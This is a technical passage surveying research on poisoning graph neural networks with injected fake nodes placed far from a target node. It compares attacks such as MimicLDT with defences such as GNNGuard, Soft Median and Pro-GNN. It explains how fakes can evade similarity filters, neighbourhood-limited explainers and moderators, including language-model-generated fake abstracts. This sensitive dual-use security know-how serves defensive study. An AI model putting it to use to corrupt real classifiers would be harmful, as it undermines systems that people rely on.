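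The table gives the percentage of targets that ended up with the attacker's chosen label. For the two long-distance attacks, the percentage covers 200 random pairs of target and label. The "near" columns give the lowest and highest rates among several attacks that work inside the target's neighbourhood.

| Model | Cora, MimicLDT | Cora, MetaLDT | Cora, near | Pubmed, MimicLDT | Pubmed, near | ogbn-arxiv, MimicLDT |
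|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 67 | 96 | 64–100 | 71 | 28–100 | 74 |
| GraphSAGE | 63 | 87 | 42–96 | 69 | 45–100† | 73 |
| GAT | 60 | 84 | 53–97 | 69 | 42–100† | 70 |
| GNNGuard | 70 | 53* | 61–100 | 70 | 45–100† | 64 |
| Soft Median GDC | 55 | 58* | 46–100 | 56 | 38–100† | 59 |
| Jaccard GCN | 66 | 91 | 33–100 | 67 | 10–100 | 63 |
| SVD-GCN | 74 | 83 | 3–100 | 60 | 9–100 | 62 |
| Pro-GNN | 59 | 55* | 57–100 | 57 | 44–100† | 58 |

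\* To save memory, Zhang cut short the training runs that MetaLDT simulates, which weakens the attack.
† One of the nearby attacks ran out of memory. On ogbn-arxiv, MetaLDT and all the nearby attacks ran out of memory.

With 200 trials, a rate of about 65% has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so the gap between 67% for the plain GCN and 70% for GNNGuard could be due to chance. Even against Soft Median GDC, the best defence, MimicLDT succeeded on more than half the targets in every dataset.

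These figures are all attack success rates, so they don't show whether a defence cut any of the fake nodes' edges. None of the five defences lists suspected fake nodes. The distance rule applies to the original graph, but some defences change which nodes exchange messages. SVD-GCN's approximation can connect papers that had no link, and Soft Median GDC first spreads each node's connections over a wider area, much as APPNP does. Against those two defences, part of the attack's effect may therefore have travelled through messages.

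The results in the table are also for an attacker who has the whole training set and knows which defence is in place. To save time, Zhang let MimicLDT use the weights of the model under attack, but on Cora it had similar success when the attacker trained a separate copy. Zhang then repeated the experiments with an attacker who prepares for a plain GCN but faces a defended model.

| Defence | MimicLDT on Cora, aware → unaware | MimicLDT on ogbn-arxiv, aware → unaware | MetaLDT on Cora, aware → unaware |
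|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 70 → 68 | 64 → 64 | 53* → 19 |
| Soft Median GDC | 55 → 29 | 59 → 42 | 58* → 30 |
| Jaccard GCN | 66 → 65 | 63 → 61 | 91 → 72 |
| SVD-GCN | 74 → 35 | 62 → 49 | 83 → 14 |
| Pro-GNN | 59 → 53 | 58 → 55 | 55* → 31 |

SVD-GCN and Soft Median GDC roughly halve MimicLDT's success on Cora when the attacker hasn't planned for them. GNNGuard and Jaccard GCN make almost no difference even then, probably because they look for dissimilar neighbours and MimicLDT makes each fake node resemble the paper it is attached to. MetaLDT loses much more of its success when the attacker doesn't know the defence, so resistance to one remote attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another.

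### Does distance itself defeat the defences?

At first sight, a comparison with AFGSM, an existing poisoning attack that injects nodes, seems to show that keeping the fake nodes away from the target helps an attack get past defences. Zhang attached two AFGSM fakes directly to each target. They fooled a plain GCN on Cora 74% of the time, but SVD-GCN only 3% of the time. On Pubmed, Jaccard GCN cut the success rate from 83% to 10%. MimicLDT, which places its fakes at a distance, succeeded 74% of the time against SVD-GCN on Cora and 67% of the time against Jaccard GCN on Pubmed.

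But MimicLDT had been tuned to each defence, and the only change Zhang describes making to AFGSM concerns its goal. The unaware version of MimicLDT is a fairer match:

| Defence, on Cora | Two AFGSM fakes next to the target | Up to 68 MimicLDT fakes far away, attacker unaware |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 69 | 68 |
| Soft Median GDC | 49 | 29 |
| Jaccard GCN | 60 | 65 |
| SVD-GCN | 3 | 35 |
| Pro-GNN | 57 | 53 |

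Only SVD-GCN stops nearby fake nodes much more often than remote ones, and Soft Median GDC does the reverse. These experiments show that attacks from a distance can still succeed, but they give little support to the idea that distance generally helps an attack get past defences of this kind.

Attacking from a distance puts the attacker at some disadvantage. Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, succeeded every time against all five defences on Cora with a budget of 34 edge changes at the target itself. Distant fake nodes are useful only to an attacker who can't edit the target's own links, or who expects the defender to check them.

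### What a defender would see

Zhang tested the natural response to a suspicious prediction by running GNNExplainer on the nearby attacks. This tool searches the target's k-hop neighbourhood for the edges that contributed most to a given prediction. At a strict setting, it found about half of the edges the attackers had added on Cora, and 52% to 93% of the edges it selected were adversarial. Zhang then used the tool's output to delete adversarial edges and retrained the model. At the most permissive setting, the attacks' success rate fell from 79–100% to 3–7%.

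This can't work on a remote fake, because the tool never looks outside the k-hop neighbourhood. Zhang argues this from the tool's design and reports no GNNExplainer run on MimicLDT, but the argument is sound for any tool that searches only there. (The thesis also adapts a tracing method that searches the training set instead, which a later section covers.)

A moderator could also read the fake papers. MimicLDT produces lists of numbers, so Zhang trained a language model to turn them into titles and abstracts. This full attack succeeded in 84% of 50 attempts against GraphSAGE on a version of ogbn-arxiv. One target was a paper on computing electromagnetic scattering, which the poisoned model moved from Numerical Analysis to Logic in Computer Science. A fake used in that attack was attached to a genuine paper about Petri nets, a way of modelling concurrent processes. The fake's abstract was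 also about Petri nets, so its subject had no apparent connection to electromagnetic scattering.

Zhang inspected the generated texts and found them readable, but readability is a weak test, and the thesis includes no test of whether moderators would distinguish them from genuine abstracts. Still, a moderator who searched for papers resembling or citing the target would have had no reason to open the injected paper.

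### Attacks on a model that is already trained

Older experiments on distance mostly hold the model's weights fixed. The best known is Takahashi's, in which changing the features of one node three hops from the target never fooled a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML. This confirms the boundary for evasion but isn't evidence against poisoning, because the model was never trained on the altered features.

In Zhang's experiments on Cora with a retrained two-layer GCN, attacks using fake nodes at least four hops from the target succeeded 67% or 96% of the time, depending on the attack. Zhang added up to 68 nodes, whereas Takahashi altered only one. But if a two-layer model is fixed, changing only the features of nodes three hops from the target can't affect the target's prediction, whatever the budget.

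Inside the receptive field, distance makes evasion harder but not impossible. On Citeseer, Takahashi's attack succeeded 87% of the time from three hops away against a three-layer network, and 64% from four hops away against a four-layer network. Attacks from farther away also changed more predictions for nodes other than the target, which gives a defender more errors to notice. On Cora-ML, an attack from a direct neighbour typically changed the predictions of four other papers, while one from two hops away changed 13 or 14 because it needed a larger change in features.

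Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, put tighter limits on the attacker, who again controls one existing node but may change only a few of its features. Their two-layer GCN had the following accuracy:

| Attacker | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| Random node within reach | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% |
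| Random node within reach, not a neighbour | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| The target itself | 53.4% | 23.4% | 46.3% |

In another experiment, on eight-layer models, the attack weakened as the attacker moved outwards one hop at a time. The effect levelled off at about four hops, although the model could in principle read nodes eight hops away. The paper's suggested explanation is that the extra layers learn to pass on little of their input. A deep model's practical reach can therefore be shorter than its number of layers suggests. This narrows the area where direct effects matter, but doesn't change how a fake node affects the model's weights.

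Defended models did not follow a consistent pattern either. On Cora, an attacker that was not a neighbour of the target lowered the accuracy of a GCN trained to be robust only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The same kind of attacker lowered the accuracy of a GCN using the soft medoid, a robust form of averaging, from 78.8% to 52.4%, a far larger drop than for the ordinary GCN.

### Where poisoning attacks put their changes

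If the effect through training matters, a poisoning attack that can change any part of the graph should often make changes near labelled nodes. In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted where such changes fall. They used a tenth of the nodes in Cora for training and let Zügner and Günnemann's untargeted attack add or remove edges, with the number of changes set at 10% of the original edge count. Of the 505 changes, 60 were between two training nodes, 442 were between a training node and a test node, and three were between two test nodes. A second gradient-based attack, PGD, made 495 changes, of which eight were between two test nodes.

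Most of the changes therefore touched a test node as well, so the counts can't separate the two effects. An edge between a training node and a test node disturbs the weights and also sends new messages to the test node. Li and colleagues get more out of varying the size of the training set. They divide the share of changes in each part of the graph by the share of original edges there, so that a score of 1 means the attack has no preference. These are the scores for Zügner and Günnemann's attack:

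| Share of nodes in the training set | Training–training | Training–test | Test–test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 | 4.9 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.9 |

The preference for training nodes is strong when few nodes are labeled, disappears by the time half are, and then reverses. PGD keeps concentrating on training nodes even then, which makes it less effective. It cut accuracy from 83.6% to 77.9% when 10% of the nodes were in the training set, but had no measurable effect when 60% were.

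Zhang's success rates come from experiments that used labels for 1,708 of Cora's 2,708 papers and for 92% of Pubmed's, while the usual benchmark uses 140 and 60 labels. Attacks on the training nodes should be weakest when so many papers are labeled. With only 20 labels per topic, as in the usual benchmark, a remote attacker might need far fewer fake nodes. However, this is an inference from results on untargeted edge changes, and Zhang did not test it.

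Label flipping is the extreme case because it changes no edges or features, so a defence that examines only structure and features cannot detect it. Lingam and colleagues found a single flip that lowered a GCN's accuracy by about 17 percentage points on their tiny version of Cora-ML.

A remote fake node with a label would combine label flipping, which changes only labels, with Zhang's attack, which used fakes with chosen features and no labels. An attacker who can supply both features and labels has more options than either experiment allowed, but the argument for combining them still relies on the earlier derivation rather than a targeted test.

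### Why most injection studies leave the question open

Attackers in the literature usually stay close to the target because attaching fake nodes nearby can be very effective. When Finkelshtein and colleagues attached a single fake node directly to each target on Pubmed, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 10.1% without retraining. Zhang's review of earlier targeted attacks found that they edit the target's k-hop neighbourhood or connect a fake node directly to the target. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes targeted structural attacks as ones that manipulate the edges connected to a specific node, which excludes remote attacks. The analysis in *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) also covers only nodes within two hops of the fake node.

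Many injection attacks also don't involve poisoning. Zhang had to leave four prominent ones out of the comparison because they add their fakes after training. One was the camouflage method from *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, the source of the earlier finding that standard outlier detectors still caught 91% of fakes designed to hide. Those fakes had to work through messages to the nodes they were attacking. A remote poisoning fake has to change how a labelled paper looks during training. That may require more conspicuous features or less conspicuous ones, and the 91% figure doesn't show which.

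Experiments with untargeted poisoning come closer to testing a remote attack. *GANI* (2022) injects fake nodes before training to lower accuracy across the whole graph, then retrains the model to measure the damage. There is no single target to measure distance from, but a detector tested on these fakes has to find them without knowing which nodes they are meant to harm, as it would in a remote attack. However, a detector that catches them could still miss MimicLDT's fakes, because an attack on the whole graph has to disturb many predictions and MimicLDT needs to change only one.

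## What robust aggregation checks and what it misses

Robust aggregation gives suspicious or extreme neighbours less weight when a node combines its neighbours' messages during message passing. It suits an attack in which the fake paper cites the target directly, because the fake is then one of the target's few neighbours, most of them genuine, and may stand out. A remote fake is never among the target's neighbours, but it may be a neighbour of a labelled paper, where the defence also runs.

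### How GNNGuard weighs a neighbour

*GNNGUARD* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) starts from the finding that the most damaging earlier attacks add edges between nodes with different features and labels. Its defence, GNNGuard, can be added to most GNNs and does four things in each layer.

1. It scores every edge by the cosine similarity of the two nodes' current representations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common:

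$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\lVert h_u \rVert\, \lVert h_v \rVert}$$

2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 around each node. With $n_u$ the number of $u$'s neighbours that have a nonzero score,

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{n_u}{n_u + 1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n_u + 1}$$

3. It decides whether to cut the edge. The two weights $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ usually differ, because each depends on a different set of neighbours. GNNGuard combines them using learned coefficients, squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1, and sets the edge's weight to zero if that number is below a threshold, 0.5 in the experiments. Call the weight after this step $\hat{\alpha}_{uv}$.

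4. It blends the result with the weight from the previous layer, so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly during training:

$$\omega_{uv}^{(k)} = \beta\, \omega_{uv}^{(k-1)} + (1 - \beta)\, \hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{(k)}$$

GNNGuard multiplies the message from $v$ to $u$ by the final weight $\omega_{uv}$. An edge that it cuts only in the second layer keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its first-layer weight, because GNNGuard carries over part of each edge's weight from the previous layer. The model learns $\beta$, except in the first layer, where it is zero.

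Zhang and Zitnik tested a two-layer version of GNNGuard on 40 targets per dataset, retraining the model on each attacked graph. When the attacker edited the target's own edges on Cora, an ordinary GCN classified 25.0% of the targets correctly, and a GCN with GNNGuard classified 70.5% correctly. When the attacker edited the edges of five of the target's neighbours, the figures were 41.0% and 66.5%. Both attacks stay within the two-layer receptive field, since a new edge at a neighbour ends two hops from the target. On clean Cora data, GNNGuard lowered accuracy slightly, from 82.6% to 81.7%.

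Cutting edges contributed more to GNNGuard's defence than its memory did. On ogbn-arxiv, when the attacker edited the target's own edges, the GCN's accuracy was 23.5% with no defence, 35.0% with GNNGuard minus the cutting step, 40.5% with GNNGuard minus the memory, and 42.5% with the full GNNGuard.

### One outlier among the target's neighbours

Suppose each paper has two features, the number of words about networks and the number about logic. The target T is a networks paper with features (4, 0). Three genuine papers share an edge with T: A (4, 3), B (3, 0) and C (5, 0). The attacker adds a fake paper, X, with features (7, 24), and has it cite T. A one-layer model, again without learned weights, classifies T by whichever feature is larger after aggregation.

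A plain average gives (4.6, 5.4), so T is classified under Logic. GNNGuard scores A at 0.80, B and C at 1, and X at 0.28. After normalisation, X's weight is 0.07 instead of 0.20, and T's result is (4.2, 2.4), which returns it to Networks. If the threshold then cuts X's edge, the result is (3.7, 0.6).

A different family of defences borrows from robust statistics, where the standard example is the median. One huge number can drag an average anywhere, but it can't move the median of a mostly honest group very far. Soft Median, which Geisler and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this to a neighbourhood. It takes the median of each feature separately to get a central point $\bar{x}$, and weights each paper by how close it is to that point:

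$$\mathrm{SoftMedian}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_i s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert / (\tau \sqrt{d})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\lVert x_j - \bar{x} \rVert / (\tau \sqrt{d})\big)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strict the method is. A very high temperature gives the plain average, and a very low one keeps only the papers nearest the centre. In the example the central point is (4, 0). X is 24.2 away from it and no genuine paper is more than 3 away. With $\tau = 1$ the weights are:

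| Paper | Plain average | GNNGuard, before cutting | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (itself) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| X (fake) | 0.20 | 0.07 | below 0.0001 |
| T's features after aggregation | (4.6, 5.4) | (4.2, 2.4) | (4.0, 0.2) |

RUNG, a 2024 method, belongs to the same family. It smooths representations across edges using a penalty that grows with the difference between two neighbours up to a set limit, then stays constant. Beyond that limit the neighbour has no influence, so with a limit of 10 RUNG would ignore X.

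### The same defences when the fake is far from the target

If X is in a separate part of the graph instead of next to T, T's neighbourhood consists of T, A, B and C, with the features they had before the attack. This neighbourhood has no fake edge for GNNGuard to cut, and its first-layer scores are 0.80, 1 and 1 whether or not the attacker has uploaded anything.

The scores can change in later layers because the model computes them from representations that depend on the poisoned weights. Soft Median's distances can change even in the first layer, because it usually runs after the features have passed through a weight matrix. But every paper a filter compares at the target is genuine, so it can at most discard a genuine neighbour, which might help or hurt the prediction.

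If a long path still connects X to T, X can affect the target from slightly farther away with GNNGuard than with a plain average. The decision to cut the edge between T and A uses A's weight for T, which depends on all of A's other neighbours. Over two layers, these dependencies reach papers four hops from the target. In a two-layer model with GNNGuard, X's direct effect is therefore guaranteed to be zero only if X is at least five hops from T or no path connects them. Any effect from beyond two hops is likely to be small, since it works only by changing the weights of other papers' messages.

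### What they can do near the labelled papers

A remote fake without a label can affect the trained weights only by changing how some labelled paper looks to the model during training. Robust aggregation can counter this in the labelled paper's neighbourhood. If T in the table above were a labelled paper a long way from the real target, GNNGuard and Soft Median would suppress X in the same way, and the weights would barely change. This would protect the target even if the defender didn't know which paper it was.

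This depends on the fake being an outlier. Suppose a labelled paper has features (1, 0) and one genuine neighbour, also (1, 0). The attacker attaches four identical fakes with features (0.8, 0.6). Each has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the labelled paper, the same as genuine paper A had with T. The fakes are four of the six papers in the group, so they have 67% of the weight in a plain average. GNNGuard reduces their combined weight only to 63%. Soft Median, with $\tau = 1$, raises it to 76%, because the fakes are the majority, which puts the median at (0.8, 0.6) and makes the two genuine papers the outliers.

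Fake neighbours can easily outnumber genuine ones in a sparse graph. Papers in Cora have about four neighbours on average, and many have fewer. MimicLDT attaches up to four look-alike fakes to each labelled paper it uses, which can be enough to form a majority.

A fake paper with its own label can change the target's score through training, without changing any genuine paper's aggregated features. In the earlier example with two labelled papers, an isolated fake with features (0.6, 0.4) and the wrong label moved the target's score from +0.10 to −0.127. GNNGuard gives a paper without neighbours a weight of 1 on its own features, and the Soft Median of a single paper is that paper, so both leave the isolated fake's features unchanged. If the genuine papers' aggregated features are also the same as in that example, the target's score is still −0.127 under either defence.

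The attacker could also have the fake cite one paper, as in the version where a fake with features (0.7, 0.3) cites an unlabelled paper with features (0.5, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.93, so GNNGuard is unlikely to cut the edge. Its weights don't help either, because normalisation gives a paper's only neighbour a weight of one half for any nonzero similarity score. This is the same as the plain average, so the target's score is again −0.127.

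Even if the edge were cut, the target would still be misclassified, with a score of −0.038. GNNGuard sets the fake node's weight on its own features before the cut, so those features would still enter training at half strength, as (0.35, 0.15), with the wrong label.

### Why limiting neighbours doesn't limit labels

If fewer than half the papers in a neighbourhood are fake, taking the median limits how far they can move that neighbourhood's result, however extreme their features. It doesn't limit the effect their labels can have on the model, because labels don't pass through the aggregator.

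In the linear model used earlier, the damage from a labelled fake depends on its aggregated features and on the gap between its label and the old model's prediction. A robust aggregator can limit how much any one neighbour changes those features. It does not reduce the gap, and it is not designed to reject features that look normal, such as those of the mislabelled copy of paper $a$ that did the most damage in that example.

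Extreme features aren't especially useful to this attacker. The isolated fake, with features (0.6, 0.4), lowers the target's score by 0.227. If its features were ten times as large, (6, 4), it would lower the score by only 0.193. Training fits a very long feature vector by adjusting the weights slightly, and this has less effect on a target of normal length.

In a real GNN too, neither GNNGuard nor Soft Median changes how much a labelled node's term counts in the training loss. To limit a label's influence on training, the defender would have to either change the loss, for example by capping how much any one labelled node can contribute, or collect enough correct labels to outweigh the false ones.

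### GNNGuard's strong results in a 2026 benchmark

The best recent evidence for robust aggregation comes from *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* by Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026). They compared attacks and defences under the same conditions in about 453,000 training runs, tuning each model on clean data and using several random splits. They chose 50 targets at a time, including the papers with the most and the fewest neighbours. The model had classified every target correctly before the attack.

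GNNGuard was the best defence on the three citation networks when attacks were limited to one edit per target. The attacks caused it to misclassify an average of 5.01% of targets under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning. The table gives the average over seven attacks for each dataset, with the GCN row calculated from the published rates.

| Model, one edit per target | Cora, evasion → poisoning | Citeseer, evasion → poisoning | Pubmed, evasion → poisoning |
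|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 26.7% → 29.4% | 25.4% → 29.9% | 30.6% → 30.3% |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% → 8.2% | 3.9% → 4.5% | 3.8% → 5.1% |
| RUNG | 18.6% → 18.8% | 18.6% → 19.0% | exceeded the time limit |

With five edits GNNGuard's average rose to 17.6%, over evasion and poisoning together, and RUNG's to 33.2%.

None of this tests an injected node far from the target. The attacks change edges between existing nodes, and the main experiments inject no nodes. The simplest attack, which Ngo and colleagues designed as a baseline, either links the target to a well-connected node or removes one of the target's edges. Another, SGA, searches a small subgraph centred on the target. The other five choose edits by their expected effect on the target, and nothing in their descriptions limits those edits to nodes outside the receptive field.

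The results also suggest that most of the damage came through messages. Under evasion, all of it must have come that way, because the weights are fixed. Retraining on the attacked graph added less than one percentage point to GNNGuard's average and about two points to the GCN's. The damage also depended heavily on how many neighbours the target had, as it would if the edits worked by diluting the target's own neighbourhood. In evasion tests on Cora, the three strongest attacks caused undefended models to misclassify 88% of targets that had one neighbour and 18% of those that had fifteen.

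The attackers mostly prepared their edits against an undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. The baseline, which is close to random, did the most damage in 18 of the 45 poisoning comparisons that Ngo and colleagues summarise for defended models. The more elaborate attacks may therefore have lost much of their advantage simply because they were designed for something else. (The next section covers attacks designed for a particular defence.)

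GNNGuard scored perfectly on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, because it cut every edge. Linked pages in this dataset often have different labels and dissimilar features. With the edges gone, no attack changed any prediction. All the targets were correctly classified before the attacks, so the misclassification rate of zero shows that edge edits had no effect, but it does not measure the model's accuracy on other pages. Unlabelled fake nodes also cannot affect a model without edges, whatever their distance from the target, but a labelled fake would still enter its training loss.

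### Injected nodes against GNNGuard

Two older papers tested GNNGuard against injected nodes in a poisoning setting, and both found it much weaker than it appears on the benchmark. Neither paper kept the injected nodes away from the target nodes.

*Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues, 2023) presents NICKI, an attack on a whole class of nodes. In the running example, the attacker would want many papers on networks to be filed under Logic. The fake papers are labelled and belong to the training set. The attacker doesn't assign the labels, but makes each fake look enough like a Logic paper that whoever labels it will choose Logic. A repository that labels papers itself would be no safer if the fakes fooled its staff.

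In the version with extra camouflage, each fake node first gets links to papers in the class it imitates and features typical of that class. An optimiser then adds edges and adjusts the features to move the model's representation of the fake towards that of the average paper in the class under attack. These edges can go to any genuine node or to another fake, with no minimum distance from the papers under attack.

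The table shows accuracy on the attacked class in Cora for the camouflaged version. EGNNGuard is a simpler variant of GNNGuard that cuts every edge whose similarity is below a fixed threshold.

| Model | No fakes | Fakes equal to 3% of the class | Fakes equal to 10% of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 81.9% | 74.1% | 71.0% |
| GNNGuard | 44.8% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| EGNNGuard | 81.6% | 55.2% | 8.6% |

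The GNNGuard row is hard to interpret because the model misclassified most of the class even before the attack. Zhang and Zitnik reported 81.7% accuracy over all classes of clean Cora, so the setup here may have been poor. EGNNGuard matched the GCN before the attack but ended far below it. On Citeseer, GNNGuard's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 34.2% with the smaller number of injected nodes and to zero with the larger.

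Sharma and colleagues suggest that the defences cut genuine edges and keep fake ones, because the attack leaves similarity across edges at least as high as before. That would explain why the defended models did worse than an ordinary GCN. The fake nodes' labels probably mattered too, but some of these nodes may have been next to the papers they were meant to affect, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came through training. It does show that a similarity filter can make poisoning by labelled fake nodes worse.

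*Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes LPGIA, an attack that links fake nodes directly to their targets. LPGIA chooses a wrong class for every genuine node, groups the nodes that share a wrong class, and connects each fake node to several nodes in one group. It then gives each fake node features that the model associates with that class. The fake nodes numbered 5% of the nodes.

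GNNGuard made practically no difference against the fakes Zhu and colleagues built, even though every fake sat beside its victim, where the defence could filter its messages. After poisoning on Cora, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 76.5% for a GCN and from 83.7% to 76.4% for GNNGuard. On Cora-ML, it fell from 86.0% to 76.4% for the GCN and from 85.8% to 75.9% for GNNGuard. Under evasion, where fakes act only through messages, GNNGuard did slightly worse on Cora, at 74.6%, so messages alone did at least as much damage as poisoning.

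### Better text, better comparisons

GNNGuard's results depend on how well the features capture what a paper is about. Most of the older experiments describe a paper by the words it contains. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, repeated the comparison on ten datasets using RoBERTa, a language model that turns each node's text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. With these features, GNNGuard was among the best defences against edge changes made after training. Guardual, a variant that sets its own filtering threshold, was the best of the robust GNNs in that setting.

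The order of the models changed under poisoning. Lei and colleagues let an attacker alter up to 30% of the edges in the training graph and found that models which spread information over longer distances, such as APPNP, did better. They attribute this to the models' flexible use of more distant neighbours. The attack was untargeted, so the ranking doesn't show which model would best protect a single target from a distant injected node.

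GNNGuard is vulnerable when an attacker can write text. In one evasion test, text from a language model replaced the original text of 40% of the test nodes, and the edges stayed the same. GNNGuard did badly, while an ordinary GCN held up well. This is probably because a node with false text no longer resembles its genuine neighbours, so GNNGuard's filter cuts it off from them, and they can't correct the prediction.

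An attacker who can only inject nodes can't rewrite genuine papers, but can choose the text of the fakes. A good language model should make it easier to notice a fake about electromagnetism attached to a paper about logic. It should help less with a fake like Zhang's Petri net abstract, which was on the same subject as the genuine paper it was attached to.

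## What structure learning and edge pruning miss

Robust aggregation works inside the model, one neighbourhood at a time. Structure learning and edge pruning change the graph itself, deleting or re-weighting citations before or during training. These methods examine every edge, so the model's depth doesn't limit what they cover, and a fake citation ten hops from the target gets the same check as one beside it. They can still miss a distant injected node because its edges look normal or because the harm doesn't come through an edge.

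### Two filters that run before training

The simplest filter came from an experiment with adjustable edge weights. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) used Nettack to attack one paper in Cora-ML, and the retrained GCN assigned that paper the wrong topic with 99.8% confidence. When they let training adjust the edge weights along with the model's own weights, the GCN assigned the right topic with 91.2% confidence. Training had given low weights to most of the edges between papers with no words in common, and the attack had added all of those edges.

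Wu and colleagues replaced this learning with a fixed rule called GCN-Jaccard. For each edge it computes the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of words that appear in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ each count the words that appear in one paper but not the other. GCN-Jaccard deletes every edge that scores at or below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

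Even a threshold of zero, which deletes only edges between papers with no shared words, worked well against attackers who didn't expect it. After Nettack had attacked 40 papers in Cora-ML, a GCN classified 2.5% of them correctly without the filter and 60.0% with it. On Citeseer the figures were 2.5% and 77.5%. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. But Nettack altered the targets' own features and edges, so these figures don't measure how well the filter works against remote attacks.

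A fake paper can pass this filter easily. If the fake has 20 distinct words and the paper it cites has 18, one shared word gives a similarity of 1/37, or 0.027. That is enough when the threshold is zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the fake needs four shared words, and a fake on the same subject as the paper it cites would probably have that many.

GCN-SVD ignores the words and looks at the pattern of edges. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) traces it to an observation by Entezari and colleagues that Nettack mostly changes the part of the graph associated with small singular values. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix of edges as a sum of patterns, each with a singular value for its strength. GCN-SVD keeps the $r$ strongest:

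$$A = U \Sigma V^\top \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top = A_r$$

It then trains a GCN on $A_r$. In isolation, a paper with $d$ neighbours that don't cite one another produces a pattern of strength $\sqrt{d}$, and $m$ papers that all cite one another produce a pattern of strength $m - 1$. A single fake paper that cites one obscure paper will usually fall below the cutoff. Five fake papers that all cite one another have strength 4, the same as a genuine paper with 16 such neighbours, so they are more likely to survive.

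### Pro-GNN learns the edges along with the model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, combined these ideas in Pro-GNN, which treats the true graph as an unknown to estimate. It learns a symmetric matrix $S$ of edge weights between 0 and 1, together with the model's weights $\theta$, by minimising

$$\lVert A - S \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert S \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert S \rVert_* + \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X) + \gamma\, L_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, S, X, Y_L)$$

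- $\lVert A - S \rVert_F^2$ adds up the squared differences between the learned edges and the observed ones. It keeps $S$ close to the graph the defender received, on the assumption that the attacker changed only a small part of it.
- $\lVert S \rVert_1$ is the sum of all the edge weights. Penalising it keeps the graph sparse.
- $\lVert S \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values, and penalising it favours a low-rank graph. Jin and colleagues found that Zügner and Günnemann's attack raised the graph's rank, and that deleting the adversarial edges lowered it faster than deleting normal ones.
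- $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X)$ equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij} \lVert x_i/\sqrt{d_i} - x_j/\sqrt{d_j} \rVert^2$, where $x_i$ is a paper's feature vector and $d_i$ the total weight of its edges. It penalises edges between papers with different features.
- $L_{\text{GNN}}$ is the usual training loss on labelled papers, computed with $S$ in place of $A$.

Pro-GNN starts with $S = A$ and random model weights $\theta$, then alternates between updating $S$ and updating $\theta$. To update $S$, it holds $\theta$ fixed and takes a gradient step on the closeness, smoothness and classification terms. It then subtracts a small amount from every singular value, and then from every edge weight, stopping at zero each time. Finally, it makes $S$ symmetric again and clips its entries to between 0 and 1. To update $\theta$, it holds $S$ fixed and trains as usual for several steps.

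A simplified version shows how this treats a single citation. Leave out the rank and classification terms and the division by $\sqrt{d}$, and let $D$ be the squared distance between the two papers' features. The best weight for an observed edge is then

$$1 - \frac{2\alpha + \lambda D}{4}$$

or zero if that is negative. For a pair of papers with no observed edge, the best weight is always zero. A fake citation between papers with identical features therefore keeps nearly all its weight, since $\alpha$ is small (Jin and colleagues tried values from 0.00025 to 0.064).

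In their main test, Jin and colleagues used Zügner and Günnemann's untargeted attack and capped the number of changed edges at 25% of the original total. The table gives accuracy at that cap and, for comparison, the accuracy of a network that ignores citations.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, attacked | Pubmed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5% | 47.5% | 56.9% | 75.5% |
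| GCN-Jaccard | 82.1% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 83.7% |
| GCN-SVD | 80.6% | 52.1% | 57.2% | 82.7% |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 86.8% |
| No citations at all | | 62.1% | 63.8% | 84.1% |

Pro-GNN did best by a clear margin. On all three attacked graphs, deleting every citation would have worked better than either simple filter.

Jin and colleagues also found that, on Pubmed, Pro-GNN learned much smaller weights for adversarial edges than for normal ones. A defender could therefore use it to rank suspicious citations as well as to preserve accuracy. But it solves a narrow problem, in which the attacker changes edges among existing papers and every feature and label is genuine.

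### What cleaning the edges does to a remote fake

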